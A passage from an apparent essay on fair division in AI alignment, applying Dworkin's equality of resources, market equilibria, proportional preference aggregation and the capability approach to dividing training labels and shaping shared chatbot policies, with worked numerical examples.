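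Bundles of equal value can contain very different things. *Dworkin's Auction* (Pomona College, 2022) gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan, which can be worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming because so many other people want to live in Manhattan. The price of something a person owns measures what Dworkin calls "the value others forgo by his having it".

Because everyone gets an equal budget, people with expensive tastes pay for them out of their own share. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, discusses Dworkin's character Louis, who has cultivated such tastes. Louis can spend his shells in the auction on whatever he likes, and he ends up less satisfied than the others. But the division still passes the envy test, because he doesn't prefer anyone else's bundle to his own.

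Heath thinks the name "equality of resources" is misleading, since the auction equalises how much welfare other people give up for each person's bundle. If that's right, Dworkin can partly answer Nicholas's objection that a taste is "expensive" only if one has already decided to count resources, because Louis's taste is expensive in terms of what other people want.

### Computing the prices

Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It consists of prices and a division of the goods in which everyone gets the best bundle they can afford and demand equals supply. The developer can compute it without holding an auction, using a method Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959.

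Daskalakis, in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, explains the idea by asking what a central planner should maximise. The sum of the buyers' scores won't work, because buyers who doubled all their scores would get more. Buyers also shouldn't gain by splitting into two people with half the money each. Both requirements hold if the planner multiplies the scores together, after raising each to the power of that buyer's budget:

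$$\max_x \; \prod_i u_i(x_i)^{m_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le q_j \;\text{ for every resource } j.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the amount of resource $j$ that stakeholder $i$ receives, $m_i$ is the stakeholder's budget, $q_j$ is the supply and $u_i$ is the utility of the bundle. If stakeholder $i$ doubles every score, the product grows by a factor of $2^{m_i}$ for every division, so the best division stays the same. With equal budgets, the program maximises Nash welfare, which is the power mean with $p=0$.

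The program doesn't mention prices and doesn't limit anybody's spending, but both follow from it. Suppose that utilities are linear, $u_i=\sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}$, so that $v_{ij}$ is what one unit of $j$ is worth to $i$. At the optimum, each resource has a number $p_j$, which tells us how much one more unit of it would raise the logarithm of the product, and

$$\frac{m_i v_{ij}}{u_i} \le p_j, \quad \text{with equality whenever } x_{ij}>0.$$

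We can read $p_j$ as a price. Rearranging gives $v_{ij}/p_j \le u_i/m_i$, so stakeholders receive only the resources that give them the most value per unit of budget. If we multiply the equality by $x_{ij}$ and sum over all resources, we get $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = m_i$, which means each stakeholder spends exactly their budget.

Lecture slides from the University of Illinois derive three guarantees for equal budgets. Nobody envies anybody, because anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it with the same budget. The division is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Each of the $n$ stakeholders also gets at least $1/n$ of the value they place on all the resources, because they like their own bundle at least as much as each of the $n$ bundles that make up the whole.

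The original program covered linear utilities. *Market equilibria for homothetic, quasi-concave utilities and economies of scale in production*, by Jain, Vazirani and Ye, extends it to stakeholders who want resources in the same proportions whether their budget is large or small. The extension allows for diminishing returns, such as a benefit that grows with the square root of the number of labels, but it doesn't cover a stakeholder who needs ten medical labels first and wants only legal ones after that.

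The program needs a zero point because adding a constant to a stakeholder's scores would change the product of everyone's scores, even though it wouldn't change what that stakeholder would buy. Having no labels is a natural zero, but a chatbot's answers have no such point, so Zhong and colleagues had to choose a constant.

### Two hundred labels

Suppose a developer has 100 legal and 100 medical expert labels to divide between two stakeholders, L and M. L runs a legal advice service and values a legal label at 3 and a medical one at 1. M values both kinds at 1. Each stakeholder gets 100 tokens to spend on labels.

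At a price of one token per label, L buys all the legal labels, and M, who doesn't care which kind to buy, takes the medical ones. No other prices match demand to supply. If legal labels cost more than medical ones, M would spend everything on medical labels and want more than there are. If legal labels cost less, both would want only those.

Max-min on scores instead moves legal labels from L to M until the two stakeholders' scores are equal, which happens when L has 50 legal labels and M has everything else.

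| Rule | L receives | M receives | L's true score | M's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 100 legal | 100 medical | 300 | 100 |
| Equal budgets, M's scores halved | 100 legal | 100 medical | 300 | 100 |
| Max-min | 50 legal | 50 legal, 100 medical | 150 | 150 |
| Max-min, M's scores halved | about 29 legal | about 71 legal, 100 medical | 86 | 171 |

Under max-min, M gets 150 labels but could get about 171 by halving every score. With equal budgets, neither stakeholder gains by rescaling their scores, though M could still gain by overstating how much legal labels matter relative to medical ones. Someone who understates their scores, a careless labeler and a person who really gets half as much out of every label would all receive 100 labels.

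People who believe in equal satisfaction will object that L's score is three times M's. That comparison assumes that one of L's points means the same as one of M's, which we can't determine from the scores. L can object to max-min without comparing its points with M's, because L values its own 50 labels at 150 and M's bundle at 250.

An equal budget doesn't protect L from changes in M's tastes, however. If M also starts to value legal labels at 3, their price rises to 1.5 tokens and that of medical labels falls to 0.5. L's 100 tokens now buy a bundle worth 200 to L instead of 300. L's tastes are the same, but they have become more expensive to satisfy. Cohen would call this bad luck that may deserve compensation, while for Dworkin the higher price just reflects what M now gives up when L takes legal labels.

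### Max-min applied to shares

Max-min has fewer problems when applied to shares of something countable. Computer schedulers have long used it to divide processor time. Each of $n$ users gets $1/n$ of the time, whatever one user doesn't need goes to the rest, and nobody gains by asking for more than they can use.

What to equalise is less obvious when users need several resources in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) identifies each user's dominant resource, the one they hold the largest fraction of, and applies max-min to those fractions.

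Their example is a computer cluster with 9 processors (CPUs) and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so user 1's dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, so user 2's dominant resource is CPUs, at 1/3 of the total. If user 1 runs $a$ tasks and user 2 runs $b$, their dominant shares are equal when $2a/9=b/3$. The CPUs run out when $a+3b=9$. Solving the two equations gives $a=3$ and $b=2$. User 1 gets 3 CPUs and 12 GB, user 2 gets 6 CPUs and 2 GB, and each holds two thirds of their dominant resource. The remaining 4 GB stay idle because neither user can run another task without more CPUs.

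The scheduler starts the next task for whoever has the smallest dominant share. This is Chakraborty and colleagues' training loop, except that it compares shares instead of satisfaction scores. The scheduler can look up the shares in its own records.

Ghodsi and colleagues prove that users can't get more by lying about what their tasks need, and that nobody would do better with a fixed $1/n$ of every resource. The allocation is also envy-free and Pareto efficient, and when one user leaves, nobody else loses anything. However, adding more of a resource can leave some user with less. Any rule that is efficient and guarantees everybody a $1/n$ share has this problem.

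Adding up each user's percentages of the resources and equalising the totals can break the guarantee. Suppose a cluster has 70 CPUs and 70 GB of memory, and each of one user's tasks needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB, while each of another's needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. The first user would get 43 per cent of both resources and would be better off with half the cluster. An equal-income market keeps the guarantee, but in the 9-CPU example it gives 91 per cent of the memory to user 1 and only 55 per cent of the CPUs to user 2. Ghodsi and colleagues consider this less fair, although the market leaves no resources idle.

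The Kube-Batch cluster scheduler's documentation, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, lists GPUs among the resources that can be dominant, so a developer could already use this method to divide fine-tuning compute. It could also divide labels if each stakeholder's training runs used labels and GPU-hours in a fixed ratio. But the method doesn't suit L and M, because M is happy to replace one kind of label with the other and so doesn't need them in a fixed ratio.

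### When the same budget buys less

Halving M's scores did not change the equal-budget outcome. That is welcome if M is lying or has an expensive taste. But if M writes in Tigrinya, and the model knows so little of the language that each label really helps M half as much, M still gets only 100 labels.

The language is a conversion factor, a personal or social condition that determines how much someone can do with a given resource. Sen's complaint that Rawls ignored what goods do for people applies to any equal budget. Dworkin also counts health and talent as resources, but Clayton notes that these are personal and can't be transferred. An auction can't reassign eyesight, so for personal resources Dworkin gives up the envy test and turns to insurance.

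The insurance depends on the distinction between *option luck* and *brute luck*. If two people with equal budgets play the same casino game and one loses, that person has bad option luck, because they chose to gamble. A person born blind has bad brute luck, without having chosen the risk. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If two people could both have insured their houses against earthquakes and one spent the money on a trip instead, their shares don't become unequal when that person loses their house.

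Nobody sells insurance against something that has already happened. So Dworkin asks what cover people would have bought if they'd had equal budgets and known how common a condition is, but not whether they had it themselves. The state would then charge everyone the premium for the average policy through taxes and pay the benefit to those who have the condition.

A developer could do this with labels. Suppose 100 stakeholders have 100 labels each, and five of them write in languages where a label is only a quarter as effective. How much insurance people would buy depends on their attitude to risk. Let $x$ be the number of labels a person has multiplied by the effectiveness of each label, and suppose that everyone maximises the expected value of some function of $x$.

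If the function is $\log x$, they take out no insurance. An extra 1 per cent of labels raises $\log x$ by the same amount in any language, so it's no more valuable to the unlucky five. If the function is $-1/x$, which reflects more caution, everyone gives up just under 5 labels and each of the five receives about 95. Each of the five then has 190 labels, against 95 for everybody else, but gets only half as much out of them in total. People who cared only about the worst case would insure until all outcomes were equal, which takes 348 labels for each of the five and leaves 87 for each of the others.

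These attitudes to risk match exponents of the power mean, with the logarithm corresponding to $p=0$, $-1/x$ to $p=-1$, and extreme caution to max-min. The developer still has to find an exponent, but it can ask people how much risk they would accept. It also applies the exponent to a quantity it can check by testing the model in each language, instead of to satisfaction scores.

Pomona College's notes raise two doubts about the scheme. People who never had a chance to buy the policy didn't take a gamble, so it's unclear why their bad luck should count as option luck. And the average policy may not pay enough to cover what a disabled person needs.

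Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, debate a related objection. Otsuka argues that equal resources require that nobody envy anybody else's total endowment, including health and talents. Partial insurance fails this test, as it does for the five stakeholders with 190 labels each. But some conditions are impossible or extremely expensive to compensate for, so removing all envy would mean making everybody else worse off. Otsuka accepts that equality of resources would then demand "mutually shared misery". Dworkin replies that people only need to face equal risks beforehand. Williams considers this the main advantage of insurance because it limits transfers to what people would have chosen themselves, whereas absolute priority for the worst-off sets no limit.

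Otsuka's best example is a terrible illness for which people can at first buy only expensive insurance that covers a barely effective treatment. Then somebody discovers a cure that cheap insurance covers. This seems to make people's resources more equal, but Dworkin denies that it does, since everybody had the same chance to insure both before and after the discovery. Williams defends Dworkin by distinguishing whether a world is better from whether its members have fairly divided what they had. On Williams's view, the cure improves the world, but nobody was treating anybody unfairly before its discovery.

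That defence assumes nobody could have prevented the lack of a cure. In AI training, the equivalent of a cure is a base model that handles Tigrinya well, and whether one exists depends partly on which text the developer collected. I find Otsuka's view more convincing here, because a developer that chose to collect little Tigrinya text can't treat the result as a natural misfortune and offer only the insurance payment.

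### Where the auction and the envy test come apart

Dworkin presents the auction as the way to pass the envy test. Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objects that the two have no conceptual connection.

The labels example shows that a division can be envy-free without giving stakeholders equal budgets. Suppose the developer skips the auction and gives L 80 legal labels and M the other 20 plus all the medical ones. L values the two bundles at 240 and 160, and M values them at 80 and 120, so neither envies the other. The division is also Pareto efficient. But at one token per label, L has received 80 tokens' worth and M 120. L could have any number of legal labels from 67 to 100 without creating envy on either side. Equal budgets require L to have exactly 100, while the envy test does not settle who gets about a third of the legal labels. According to Clayton, Dworkin treats the test as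 necessary but not sufficient for equality.

"No connection" is a little strong, since the auction does guarantee that nobody envies anyone else's bundle. But Heath also objects that it does so only under ideal conditions. Prices measure what other people give up when someone takes a bundle only if everyone starts with the same budget and competition is perfect. Otherwise the wishes of richer bidders count for more. The envy test doesn't help when budgets are unequal either, because it can identify a division as unequal but can't rank two unequal divisions. Heath concludes that, contrary to Dworkin's claim, equality doesn't create a presumption in favour of markets.

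A developer can equalize budgets more easily than a government can, because it can issue every stakeholder the same number of tokens. Competition is harder to arrange, because with two stakeholders, or even ten, each is big enough to influence prices, and the guarantees hold only if they bid as though they couldn't.

Giving everyone equal tokens may not give them an equal start. Dworkin admits that the auction would have no appeal if the survivors had come ashore with different amounts of money. English speakers start with an advantage of this kind, because the base model was trained on an enormous amount of English. As Heath points out, the island story leaves out any advantage that people had before they landed. If the developer also leaves out the base model, the Tigrinya speaker gets the same 100 tokens as everyone else and has to rely on insurance for anything more. If the developer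 counts the base model as part of what people have received, she has a claim to a larger budget without relying on insurance. To work out how much larger, the developer would need prices from an auction that started before anyone trained the base model, but no such auction took place.

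## Giving each stakeholder an equal share of influence over a shared policy

For a default answer that everybody gets, a developer can divide the policy's probabilities among the stakeholders instead of using token budgets, which don't work in this case. With 100 stakeholders, each can put 1 per cent of the probability on the response they like best.

Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship because it has the same effect as picking one stakeholder at random and letting them decide. A response that 30 per cent of stakeholders like best appears 30 per cent of the time.

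In the earlier example with two labelers, labeler 1 likes $b$ best and labeler 2 likes $a$ best, so random dictatorship gives each response probability 1/2. Labeler 1 can halve every score, or subtract 1/4 from all of them, without changing these probabilities. Naming a different favourite would only move labeler 1's half of the probability to a response they like less. Random dictatorship is therefore strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. The fussy user and the Tigrinya speaker have as much influence as anyone else, although equal influence doesn't help the Tigrinya speaker if none of the candidate responses is in usable Tigrinya.

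A developer can use a single model instead of training one for every stakeholder and drawing one at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose between two responses to each question. If everyone's reward is a weighted sum of features, a single model that samples its answers can give each person the same average satisfaction as the random draw, or come as close as the developer likes.

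They also show that there is no limit to the fraction of the achievable welfare that the lottery may lose. If nine stakeholders slightly prefer one response and a tenth objects to it, the lottery still picks that response 90 per cent of the time, however strong the objection is. The loss was limited on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have been better off with a coin flip between the two responses. The same was true under ordinary pooled training and under the sum.

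Giving labelers equal influence gives stakeholders equal influence only if the labelers are representative. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) draws a panel from a self-selected pool of labelers so that the panel matches the population's demographics. The developer then trains either on the panel's comparisons alone or on the whole pool's, weighting each person's comparisons by their chance of selection for the panel.

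### Where the shares get lost

With only two responses, the comparisons already show what share of people prefer each one. If 60 per cent of people prefer $y$ and always say so, $y$ wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. Standard training then loses this information when it optimises the policy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a formula for the case where the model was equally likely to give either response beforehand. The best policy then gives $y$ with a probability proportional to $p^{1/\lambda}$, where $p$ is the fraction of people who prefer it and $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. In this example, the policy gives $y$ 60 per cent of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 98 per cent of the time at $\lambda=0.1$.

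Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for pooled training. A model that samples at the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities has the same average effect as picking a random labeler for each question and copying that labeler's choice. A careless labeler then loses influence by giving part of their share to responses they like less, whereas under max-min they gained influence by being careless.

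With three or more responses, even perfectly reliable comparisons don't determine the shares. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example of two populations:

| Ranking, best first | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, X and Y, response 1 beats response 2 in two thirds of comparisons, and responses 1 and 2 each beat response 3 in two thirds. But random dictatorship would choose each response with probability 1/3 in X, while in Y it would choose response 1 with probability 2/3, response 3 with probability 1/3, and never response 2. A developer who has only the pooled comparisons can't tell which of these policies is right. Asking everyone for their full ranking would settle it, but that becomes very laborious when there are many responses.

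### A policy based on the worst win rate

Kim and colleagues start from what the comparisons do rule out. People who like response $i$ best pick it every time, whatever the alternative. So the share $w_i$ of people whose favourite is $i$ can't exceed its win rate against any other response, including the one it does worst against:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to this upper bound:

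$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In both populations above, the bounds are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. They add up to 4/3, and dividing by 4/3 gives a policy of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Responses 2 and 3 get three quarters of their true shares if the population is X, and responses 1 and 3 do if it is Y.

This policy satisfies an axiom that Kim and colleagues call population-proportional alignment, which requires $\pi(y_i) \ge \alpha\, w_i$ for every response. The number $\alpha$ may depend on the population but must be above zero, and $\alpha=1$ means exact proportionality. Because $w_i \le u_i$, the policy always achieves at least $\alpha = 1/\sum_j u_j$. The developer can calculate this guarantee without knowing the shares. It is 3/4 in the example, and it is always 1 when there are only two responses. The axiom looks only at favourites and ignores how people rank everything else. (A stricter requirement,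 that no group could do better by using its share of the probability on its own, leads to the core and back to Nash welfare.)

The guarantee can get much weaker as the number of responses grows. In the earlier example, half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, so each response gets 1/3. A and C get only two thirds of their 1/2 shares, while B gets 1/3 without being anybody's favourite, only because the comparisons are also consistent with many people liking it best. No method that relies on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than $\alpha=2/M$ with $M$ responses, because when every comparison is a tie, some response gets at most $1/M$, and that response may be the favourite of half the population and the last choice of the other half.

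### What a group can gain by lying

Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but this approximation of it isn't. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30 per cent of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45 per cent rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Standard training without a KL penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score, where each person gives a response one point for every response they rank below it. Response 1 wins, but if the 45 per cent pretend to like it least, response 2 wins instead.

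| Response | True share | Standard, honest | Standard, after the lie | Proportional, honest | Proportional, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 44% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 0% | 100% | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

The lie also succeeds against the proportional policy, because it lowers response 1's worst win rate from 55 to 30 per cent. But it gains the group only 9 percentage points instead of 100, and it makes their least favourite response more common, so they are better off only if they like response 2 much more than response 1.

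A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits how much a group can gain this way. Whatever a group with true share $w$ reports, the probability of its favourite must stay below $\gamma_1 w+\gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and $\gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$, so a group can be sure of getting its favourite only if it is the whole population. For the proportional policy, the limit is $(w+1)/2$.

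The proof is short. The group has no reason to stop ranking its favourite first, so its own bound stays at $u$. Everyone else still picks their own favourites every time, so the bounds of the other responses add up to at least $1-w$. The group's favourite therefore gets at most

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w} \le \frac{w+1}{2}.$$

In the example, the expression on the left is exactly 45 per cent, so the group couldn't have found a better lie. The simpler limit on the right is 72.5 per cent. It is especially loose for small groups, because it lets a group with a 10 per cent share reach 55 per cent. This is partly because the policy can give high probability to a response that few people like best. Suppose ten equal groups have ten different favourites but all rank the same eleventh response second. That response gets 47 per cent even when nobody lies.

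### Proportionality or the majority winner

A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other in a majority vote, can't be proportional, though many people would favour such a rule. If there are only two responses and 60 per cent of stakeholders prefer $y_1$, the rule gives $y_2$ probability 0. The supporters of $y_2$ have a share of $w_2 = 0.4$, so $\pi(y_2)/w_2 = 0$, and no $\alpha$ above zero is possible.

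Kim and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a point in between, with

$$\pi(y_i) \propto u_i\, e^{\beta u_i}.$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the proportional policy, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the 60–40 case, $y_1$ gets 60 per cent at $\beta=0$, about 65 per cent at $\beta=1$ and about 92 per cent at $\beta=10$.

They tested this on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings and computed a policy from them. The win rate, which is how often people prefer the recommended film to a random one, was 0.778 for standard training and 0.599 for the proportional policy. But standard training always recommends the same film, so its proportionality $\alpha$ was 0, while the proportional policy's was 0.487, meaning that even the worst-served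 group's favourite film got about half its share. The comparisons could guarantee an $\alpha$ of only about 0.26, based on the average $u_i$ of 0.189.

On average, a group that lied gained 0.061 in probability under standard training and 0.012 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority vote. With the proportional method at $\beta=1$, the gain was less than 0.001, but the method recommended films that people liked less on average.

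The results are weaker for language models. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on ten questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. At $\beta=0$, their model's $\alpha$ was 0.088. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 0. But picking one of the ten colours at random always gives an $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, so by this measure their model did worse than random answers. People preferred its answers to the original model's 62 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for DPO.

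Kim and colleagues also trained the model on 52,000 general prompts with two simulated groups, one four times as large as the other. The groups disagreed about either how expert or how friendly an answer should be. In theory, the result should be exactly proportional when there are two kinds of response. In practice, $\alpha$ was 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for friendliness, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 under DPO. If the smaller group lost out, as the high win rates suggest, about 3 per cent of answers had its preferred level of expertise, instead of the proportional 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the answers, and call the results initial evidence.

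A model can also match the overall shares while misrepresenting each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two groups that choose an option 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and a model that gets the total right but swaps the groups' rates. This could happen even with a supposedly shared policy if the model infers from a question's wording who is asking.

### When people won't accept a lottery

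Most people probably wouldn't mind if a chatbot picked a film or a tone of voice at random, but they do mind random choices when the stakes are high, even if they can't say which option is better. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) told students about a hospital with room in intensive care for only one of two car crash victims, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who had caused the crash. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59 per cent found them equally strong, but of those asked what to do, only 17 per cent chose to flip a coin. The figures were 76 and 36 per cent when the question was what would be fair. They also cite a Swiss survey in which 26 per cent of people found a lottery acceptable for deciding where to store nuclear waste.

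One of their explanations is that people expect a decision-maker to have reasons and to be accountable for them. If a chatbot recommends surgery to one patient and waiting to another with the same symptoms because labelers disagreed, it cannot give either patient a reason for its advice. A lottery is even worse when a question has a correct answer. If 10 per cent of labelers wrongly believe that two drugs are safe together, proportional influence means telling one user in ten to combine them.

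Lotteries also fail when users can repeat a request. Suppose 80 per cent of stakeholders want the system to refuse a certain request, and it refuses 80 per cent of the time. A user who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting an answer, so the majority has almost no influence over whether that user is ultimately refused.

### Dividing slots and words instead

On contested questions, a developer can avoid the lottery by showing everybody several positions at once. Each group then has a claim to part of the list. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing a list of $k$ statements for $n$ people. It uses a language model to read what people wrote about a topic and look for a statement that even the least enthusiastic of some $n/k$ people would rate highly. The method adds this statement to the list, matches it to the $n/k$ people predicted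 to like it most, and repeats the search among those not yet matched.

If the model's predictions are perfect, no group of at least $n/k$ people can point to another statement that they all rate at or above some level while they all rate the statements they were matched with below that level. Someone who rates everything low still counts as one person, and will probably be matched to a statement late, along with whoever is left.

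Fish and colleagues tried this with 100 US residents' views on abortion policy and produced five statements. They then matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100 residents. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

Equal slots can still be unfair if one statement is much longer than another. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, instead divide a budget of $B$ words equally among $n$ people, so that each person controls $B/n$ words. A statement of $c$ words therefore needs at least $cn/B$ supporters. If nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite, the nine get 90 per cent of the words. Including both opinions without this rule could give them equal space and make the tenth person's view look as common as the other.

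The algorithm starts with the highest possible rating and looks for short statements that enough of the remaining people would rate that highly. If the supporters' combined word allowances cover a statement's length, the algorithm adds it to the list and removes just enough supporters to cover that length. Otherwise it tries longer statements, and then lower ratings. The guarantee weakens gradually when the language model makes mistakes. Suppose the model's predicted ratings are off by at most one level and its statements get at least 80 per cent of the support that the best ones would get. A group then has a complaint only if it is at least 25 per cent larger than normally required and its members' statements fall more than two levels short.

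Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on three sets of drug reviews, with two words per reviewer, and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with four words per person. Its average ratings were between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, higher on every dataset than those of four simpler methods. Asking GPT-4o for a proportional list in a single prompt gave averages between 2.8 and 3.1. A version that fixed the number of statements at five but not their length also did worse, even though its lists were two to three times as long. However, GPT-4o both wrote and rated the statements, so these results are weaker evidence than the abortion study, in which people rated the statements.

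Each list took between 31 and 65 minutes to produce. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) objects that the original method needs too many calls to a language model to run for every question. The method is more practical for a text that the developer writes once, such as a standard answer about abortion policy. It's harder to use for a model's rulebook, because the statements may contradict each other. Contradictions are fine in a description of what people think, but a model can't follow two contradictory rules.

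It also can't both refuse a request and answer it, and a lottery doesn't work there either. The developer could let a majority decide each such question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that majority voting is also strategyproof under the same assumption about rewards, but a minority of 40 per cent that always votes together could lose every time.

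## Measuring what people are able to do, and training for it

Even with an equal budget or equal influence, the Tigrinya speaker may be unable to find out from the chatbot whether her landlord can evict her. Sen's remedy was to ask what people can do with what they have.

The capability approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, starts from functionings, the things a person does or is, such as reading, being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A capability is a functioning that the person could really achieve if they chose to. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the standard example. People who fast and people who starve eat equally little, so their functionings are the same, but only those who fast could eat if they wanted to. A person's capability set contains combinations of functionings, since someone with one free evening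 a week can learn Italian or sing in a choir, but not both.

How much a resource adds to this set depends on conversion factors. Ratti and Graves list personal factors, like reading skill, social ones, like gender roles, and environmental ones, like climate. A bicycle greatly expands what a person can do in the Netherlands but hardly helps in a desert.

On this view, the fussy user has no claim to more, because he can do everything with his answers that other people can do with theirs. The two Tigrinya speakers have equal claims, although one rates her answers 2 and the other 8. The developer can measure what people are able to do by giving them a lease, letting them use the chatbot, and then asking them what the lease allows. This test works as long as people don't pretend to be unable to answer.

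The capability approach leaves open which abilities to count. A developer can use an agreed list of important abilities and set a minimum for each, or count everything a person could achieve.

### A list with minimum levels

Some capabilities aren't worth promoting. Ratti and Graves give the example of being able to become a hitman, which is more likely to reduce human flourishing than increase it. Nussbaum therefore lists ten central capabilities that a life with dignity requires: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a government should secure a threshold level of each for every citizen, though Ratti and Graves note that it isn't clear where the threshold lies.

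London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build a formal model of this for AI. Person $i$ can choose a bundle of resources $x$ from a set $\mathcal{X}_i$, which includes information and any AI systems within reach. The person also chooses a pattern of use $f$, meaning a way of putting the resources to work. Personal characteristics $c_i$ and social conditions $s_i$ are fixed at the moment of choice. Together these produce a list of functionings $b = f(x; s_i, c_i)$, and the person's freedom is the set of all the lists they could bring about:

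$$Q_i = \{\, f(x; s_i, c_i) \;:\; x \in \mathcal{X}_i,\; f \in F \,\}.$$

For the Tigrinya speaker, $x$ includes her account and a lease in English, $c_i$ includes the fact that she reads only Tigrinya, and $s_i$ includes the shortage of interpreters where she lives. One pattern of use $f$ is to paste in the lease and ask for an explanation. If the explanation is garbled, no choice of $x$ and $f$ gives her a $b$ in which she knows her rights as a tenant.

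A function $r$ then rates each $b$ on the central capabilities, and $\theta_i$ holds the minimum for each one. The person's *real* freedom is what remains after removing everything below a minimum:

$$Q_i^* = \{\, b \in Q_i \;:\; r(b) \ge \theta_i \text{ on every capability} \,\}.$$

London and Heidari hold that everybody is entitled to a $Q_i^*$ with at least one member. Because each $b$ describes a whole way of living, the person must be able to reach all the minimums at once. Someone who can afford either medicine or food, but not both, has an empty $Q_i^*$, although separate survey questions about health and nutrition might not reveal the problem.

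They derive two conditions for an interaction with a person to be permissible. The minimum condition is that the interaction must not empty $Q_i^*$. The life-plan condition is based on the person's own values. Each way of living gets a separate score on each of the person's goals, such as career and family, and the scores are not added up. A way of living is maximal if no available alternative does better on one goal and at least as well on the rest. For every maximal way of living the person had before the interaction, the person must afterwards have a way of living that is at least as good on every goal.

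The model also separates trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that saves somebody the trouble of picking up a phone adds something to $Q_i$, but it benefits them meaningfully only if it improves their central capabilities or their maximal ways of living. London and Heidari also distinguish considered values from mundane preferences. This distinction is grounds for dismissing the fussy user's complaints only if he doesn't regard good prose as part of a good life. If he does, the life-plan condition protects his access to it, for much the same reason that Cohen thought he might deserve compensation.

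The life-plan condition causes more trouble when many people share a policy, because it applies to each person separately. Suppose the developer retrains the model so that its Tigrinya becomes usable and its English legal answers get slightly worse. A lawyer whose best way of living depended on those answers now has only slightly worse ones available. Taken literally, the condition forbids this change, and any other that does the same to someone who does well under the present policy, even if it brings thousands of people above a minimum. The minimum condition alone would allow the change, as long as the lawyer stays above every threshold.

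London and Heidari want their model to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They don't offer it as a training target, and they warn against automating compliance with it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a technical reason why thresholds are awkward to train for. Reinforcement learning suits moral theories that maximise something over time, but it is less obvious how to use it for "satisficing" theories, which require only that people have enough of certain goods.

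A developer could try capping the scores. If $r_{ik}$ is person $i$'s level of capability $k$, the target

$$\sum_i \sum_k \min(r_{ik}, \theta_{ik})$$

gives no reward for anything above a minimum. But it would still leave one person far below if the same effort lifted many others a little, so the developer would again have to choose a rule for combining people.

London and Heidari let the minimum depend on personal characteristics to account for disabilities so profound that no assistance could bring a person up to the usual level. But the languages a person reads are also among the characteristics in their model, so a developer could misuse this to set a lower minimum for Tigrinya speakers because serving them is hard. That would be a mistake, since better training could raise what these speakers are able to do.

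### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid the list. They count how many goals a person could attain and give every possible goal the same weight. The AI system needs a model of the world and of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, but it doesn't need information about which goals people actually have.

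A goal is a set of states of the world, for example all the states in which a tenant has filed an appeal. The set of possible goals $\mathcal{G}_h$ for person $h$ has to be wide enough that every state fulfils at least one of them. For each goal $g$, the system calculates a number $C_h^g(s)$ for the current state $s$. This is 1 if the person has already attained the goal. If they haven't, and there is still time, it is

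$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big],$$

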